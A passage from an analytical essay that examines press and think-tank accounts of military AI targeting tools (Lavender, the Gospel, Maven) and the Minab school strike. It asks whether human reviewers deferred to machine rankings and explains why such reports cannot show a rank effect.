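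Attention apparently varied with the importance of the target. Another officer told Abraham that careful checking was worth the time for a senior commander but not for a junior militant. This habit would look like position bias on a list sorted by military importance, but it might produce no pattern by position on a list sorted by Lavender's rating, because a junior militant can have a very high rating.

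B. said the statistical system had "proven itself" and expressed more trust in it than in a soldier who had just lost a friend. This is unusually direct evidence that a reviewer deferred to a machine, but B. was describing trust in the system as a whole and did not mention trusting it more about people near the top of a list.

### The Israeli military's response

The Guardian published the military's full statement as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). In it, the military calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also says analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

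The requirement for independent checks doesn't necessarily contradict the officers' accounts, since the statement gives the rules and the officers described what people did. The denial of prediction is harder to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, whose speaker described finding "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully check the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

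Two later investigations had more sources. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, drew on interviews with more than a dozen people, three of whom confirmed that Lavender produced scores. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It describes Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the military's description. Some people may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the three reports are not necessarily independent.

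### How much checking was normal?

The Post's sources said that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours, much longer than B.'s 20 seconds. But the longest reviews can't have been routine for a list of 37,000. Checking the whole list would take about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds each and 185,000 hours at five hours each. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre early in the war. Split evenly among them, the work would take each soldier about 40 minutes at the faster rate and more than 600 hours at the slower one.

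Practice also varied between units. Some officers told Kingsley that they confirmed a militant only after hearing the person talk about their role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The Post reported that the army originally required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. It also reported that in some cases soldiers attacked without any.

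Where a listing counted as confirmation, targets were approved by default, so if reviewers neglected the bottom of a list, more of the targets there would be approved. The same neglect would reduce approvals in a unit that waited for an incriminating phone call before approving a target.

Requiring a second person to approve a target doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. The Post reports that analysts could look up the information behind a prediction, but that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a target came from an algorithm or from human sources. A commander might therefore mistake an algorithm's prediction for an analyst's conclusion. This resembles the earlier example of a commander counting the machine's ranking twice, except that here the commander may not know a machine was involved.

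RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* says that the Israeli military aims for a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. A match is good evidence if the analyst works without seeing the Gospel's answer, but an analyst who sees it first has a reason to agree with it, because a match is the goal. RUSI also doubts that the Gospel is as sophisticated and autonomous as press reports suggest.

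### Quotas, caps and missing feedback

Five officers told Kingsley that many intelligence officers were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. B. described superiors shouting for more targets. Such pressure would lower the approval threshold for every item, but a quota can also create position bias, favoring either earlier or later items.

Suppose a reviewer must propose 20 targets from a queue of 60. If they have found 20 by the 30th file, they may stop and leave the second half of the queue unread. If they have found only 12 by the 50th file, they need eight of the last ten and may accept files they would have rejected earlier. Both effects can occur even if the reviewer doesn't trust the ranking or know that one exists.

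A cap works differently because it makes nominations compete. On October 8, 2023, an Israeli order allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, so approving one strike could leave less room under the limit for another. The military called the order a precaution to limit the number of strikes, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the New York Times that officers might read it as a quota to reach. The military removed the limit two days after the order.

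Reviewers also seem to have had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Abraham's sources said that the army stopped checking the results of strikes on junior militants and often did not know whether the intended target had died. Participants in the shopping game could unlearn their trust in the top of the list only because they saw their results.

### How people use Maven

CSIS describes public demonstrations of Maven that show a map and video interface. Computer vision finds a possible target, which appears inside a yellow box. The user selects the target, compares the aircraft or other weapons available to attack it, and can order the strike in the same program.

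That part of the process is more like using a search page than item-by-item review. The user picks one box and does not have to judge the others. A possible target that nobody notices is not selected, so limited attention would lead to fewer strikes on the neglected items. An item's place on the screen might affect whether anyone notices it, but a place on a map is not a rank. Analysts may give a separate yes or no for each of the AI's labels when they validate them, but the published description isn't detailed enough to confirm this.

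*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. Participants identified and located potential targets, narrowed them down to lawful and valid ones, prioritized them, and assigned them to firing units. The software then helped users get approval for the strike from the chain of command. The study does not give the number of people who must approve, and Probasco considered operational details inappropriate to publish.

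The order of these steps matters for inferred ranker authority. If people decide which targets are valid before anyone sorts them by priority, the ranking can't influence those decisions, though it could still influence the commander who approves the strikes. Tech Brew reports that Maven creates a "prioritized list of targets" for a commander, the closest any of these accounts comes to describing a ranked queue. Tech Brew does not explain what the priorities are based on or whether the commander judges each target separately.

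### How fast do Maven's users decide?

According to Probasco, army leaders hoped that Maven would let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both choosing and dismissing targets. A targeting cell in the exercises had about 20 people. If 20 people shared the decisions equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to consider each one. This is the pace a group that size would need to meet the goal, and nobody has reported that a unit achieved it.

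It is hard to tell from the pace of the Iran war how long reviewers spent on each target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports more than 1,000 targets on the first day and a total of 13,000 within a month. One team reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would have about 86 seconds for each, but 50 teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes. Planners may also have reviewed many of the first day's targets long before the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time available for review was "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

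Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the region, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. His statement rules out a system that fires at unreviewed targets by itself, but not one in which people review targets only briefly. In the simulated drone task, a human made every final decision, yet most participants deferred to the robot when its assessment differed from theirs.

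### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The military had not updated its intelligence record after the site changed, according to Chennamkulath (2026) in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November. The public information comes from officials speaking to the press. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review. Despite the headline, those officials listed several causes: flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Palantir, which builds Maven, says there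 is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Palantir's statement and the officials' account could both be true. Software can work as designed and still display a record that is years out of date, and people can rely on it too heavily.

This strike would have passed several kinds of review. A hurried reviewer might have approved the site without opening the file. A trusting one might have read the file, had doubts and deferred to the system. A careful reviewer who was not influenced by the system might have studied the file and found nothing wrong, because the file was out of date. In the last case, a recent photograph might have helped, as correct records helped the child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania, but more time with the same file would not have.

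None of these accounts gives the school's position on any list or reports that the reviewers saw a score. Even if the school had been ranked first, nobody could attribute the reviewers' decision to its rank without knowing how they treated a similar file lower on the list.

### Why these accounts cannot show a rank effect

Reports of mistaken strikes also cover only the nominations that reviewers approved. Nominations they rejected, rightly or wrongly, lead to no strike that a journalist could investigate. Without the rejections, the reports can't show where in a list reviewers were more likely to approve an invalid nomination. Suppose that investigators trace 100 wrongful strikes to a ranked list, 30 to the top half and 70 to the bottom half. If the top half contained 60 invalid nominations and the bottom half 700, reviewers approved half of the invalid ones at the top and only a tenth of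 those at the bottom, even though most of the wrongful strikes came from the bottom.

Total harm is even less informative. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in US operations in Somalia. Even if reviewers have no preference for the top of a list, harm can rise because a machine nominates more targets, reviewers approve a larger share of them, or commanders choose heavier weapons.

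A full log of verdicts would help, but it might still mislead. Suppose reviewers approved 98% of the people Lavender rated above 90 and 80% of those it rated between 60 and 70. They may have trusted the high ratings, or the files with high ratings may have contained better evidence. Different units may also have handled different parts of the list. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a legal analysis, argues that a misleadingly high confidence score could make a commander rely too much on a system. That is plausible, and the experiments with explicit advice support it, but a log like this could not confirm it.

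The log would be much more useful if the same file appeared at different ranks, which could happen when the list updates. Someone with an unchanged file might be 40th on Monday and 90th on Tuesday because 50 people with higher ratings have joined the list. If reviewers work from the ranked list and different reviewers see the file each day, a consistent difference in their verdicts across many such files would suggest a rank effect. An analyst would still have to allow for changes in the reviewers' workload and in the quality of the surrounding files, but would not need to know whether each person was really a militant, because that is the same on both days.
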